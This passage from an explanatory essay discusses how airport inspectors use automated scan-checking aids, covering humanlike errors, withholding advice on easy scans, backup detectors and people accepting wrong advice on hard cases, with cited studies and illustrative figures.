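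The researchers propose that a developer with several equally accurate models could choose between them by how closely their errors resemble those of people. A supplier would be tempted to choose the one with the most humanlike errors, because customers who try it will think it more accurate. Whether an airport should want that model depends on whether its inspectors mostly need help with hard scans or protection from lapses on easy ones. The experiment does not show how trained inspectors would behave, since the participants were online workers and the researchers made up the advice to control its errors. Real models are also unlikely to divide so neatly into those that make human errors and those that don't.

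### Keeping easy cases away from the machine

The airport could keep the aid that fails on easy scans but hide its advice on those scans. The inspector would get them right by herself, and the aid would still help her with the blades. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues propose something similar, withholding advice on cases where most people would probably disagree with it, but they did not test it. Computer scientists have also designed systems that decide the cases where their confidence is high and pass the others to a person. Such a system is more than an automated aid, because it takes some decisions away from the user.

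The closest thing to a test is Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment with coloured borders around the maths problems. Even a simple division of work there depended on telling people which colour meant easy.

Airport scans aren't marked as easy or hard, so to withhold advice on the easy ones, an airport would need to predict which scans people find easy. It would have to collect many people's verdicts on similar scans and assume that new scans follow the same pattern. If the prediction was wrong and the aid gave no advice on a scan with a faint blade, the inspector might take that to mean the bag was safe.

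Withholding advice also misleads her about what the aid can do. In the example, she would see it get 90 scans out of 90 right and never find out that it cannot recognise a rifle in an empty bag. Her trust would be justified as long as the filter worked, but she would have no reason to object if someone later proposed letting the aid clear bags without her. Telling her that the aid gives no advice on easy scans, and why, would remove much of this danger, though it might also bring back some of the distrust the filter was meant to prevent.

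A second program could check the easy cases instead. Suppose, with invented figures, that a simple detector built only to find large, obvious weapons catches nine of the ten rifles that the aid misses and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 90 scans. The inspector would then see one miss instead of ten, but would make about two unnecessary searches. This might be the least burdensome remedy where software can recognise the easy cases, and it keeps working when nobody is watching. But a second program trained on the same kind of images as the first may well miss the same rifles.

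### Hard errors that nobody sees

All of these remedies can make people accept errors they would otherwise have caught. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, studied a task in which people had to spot conflicts between aircraft, as air traffic controllers do. Compared with people who worked without an aid, those who had one were more accurate when its advice was correct and made more errors when its advice was wrong.

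Some of that harm comes with using good advice properly. In the signal detection example, the aid is right on 90 percent of difficult images. A viewer who weighs its advice correctly is right on 90 of 100 images, and one who underrates it is right on 79. But on the ten images that the aid gets wrong, the viewer who underrates it still answers correctly about five times, while the viewer who weighs it correctly does so less than once on average.

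This is worthwhile only if the aid is right on 90 percent of those images. If it is right on 90 percent of all images but only 60 percent of the difficult ones, a viewer who relies on the overall figure will be right on about 62 of 100 difficult images, compared with 69 if she worked alone. The ship-steering aid in the second experiment by Pharmer and colleagues had a similar gap, with 80 percent of its recommendations correct overall but 59 percent correct on difficult turns.

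An inspector is also unlikely to find out when the aid gets a difficult scan wrong. When Papenmeier and colleagues put wrong labels on sentences too vague to classify, people accepted most of them, and an inspector who never learns what was in the difficult bags is no better able to spot the errors. After an easy error, she at least checks the next scan more carefully. If a remedy removes that wariness, she needs to know how often the aid is wrong on difficult scans, which even an honest figure for its overall accuracy doesn't show.
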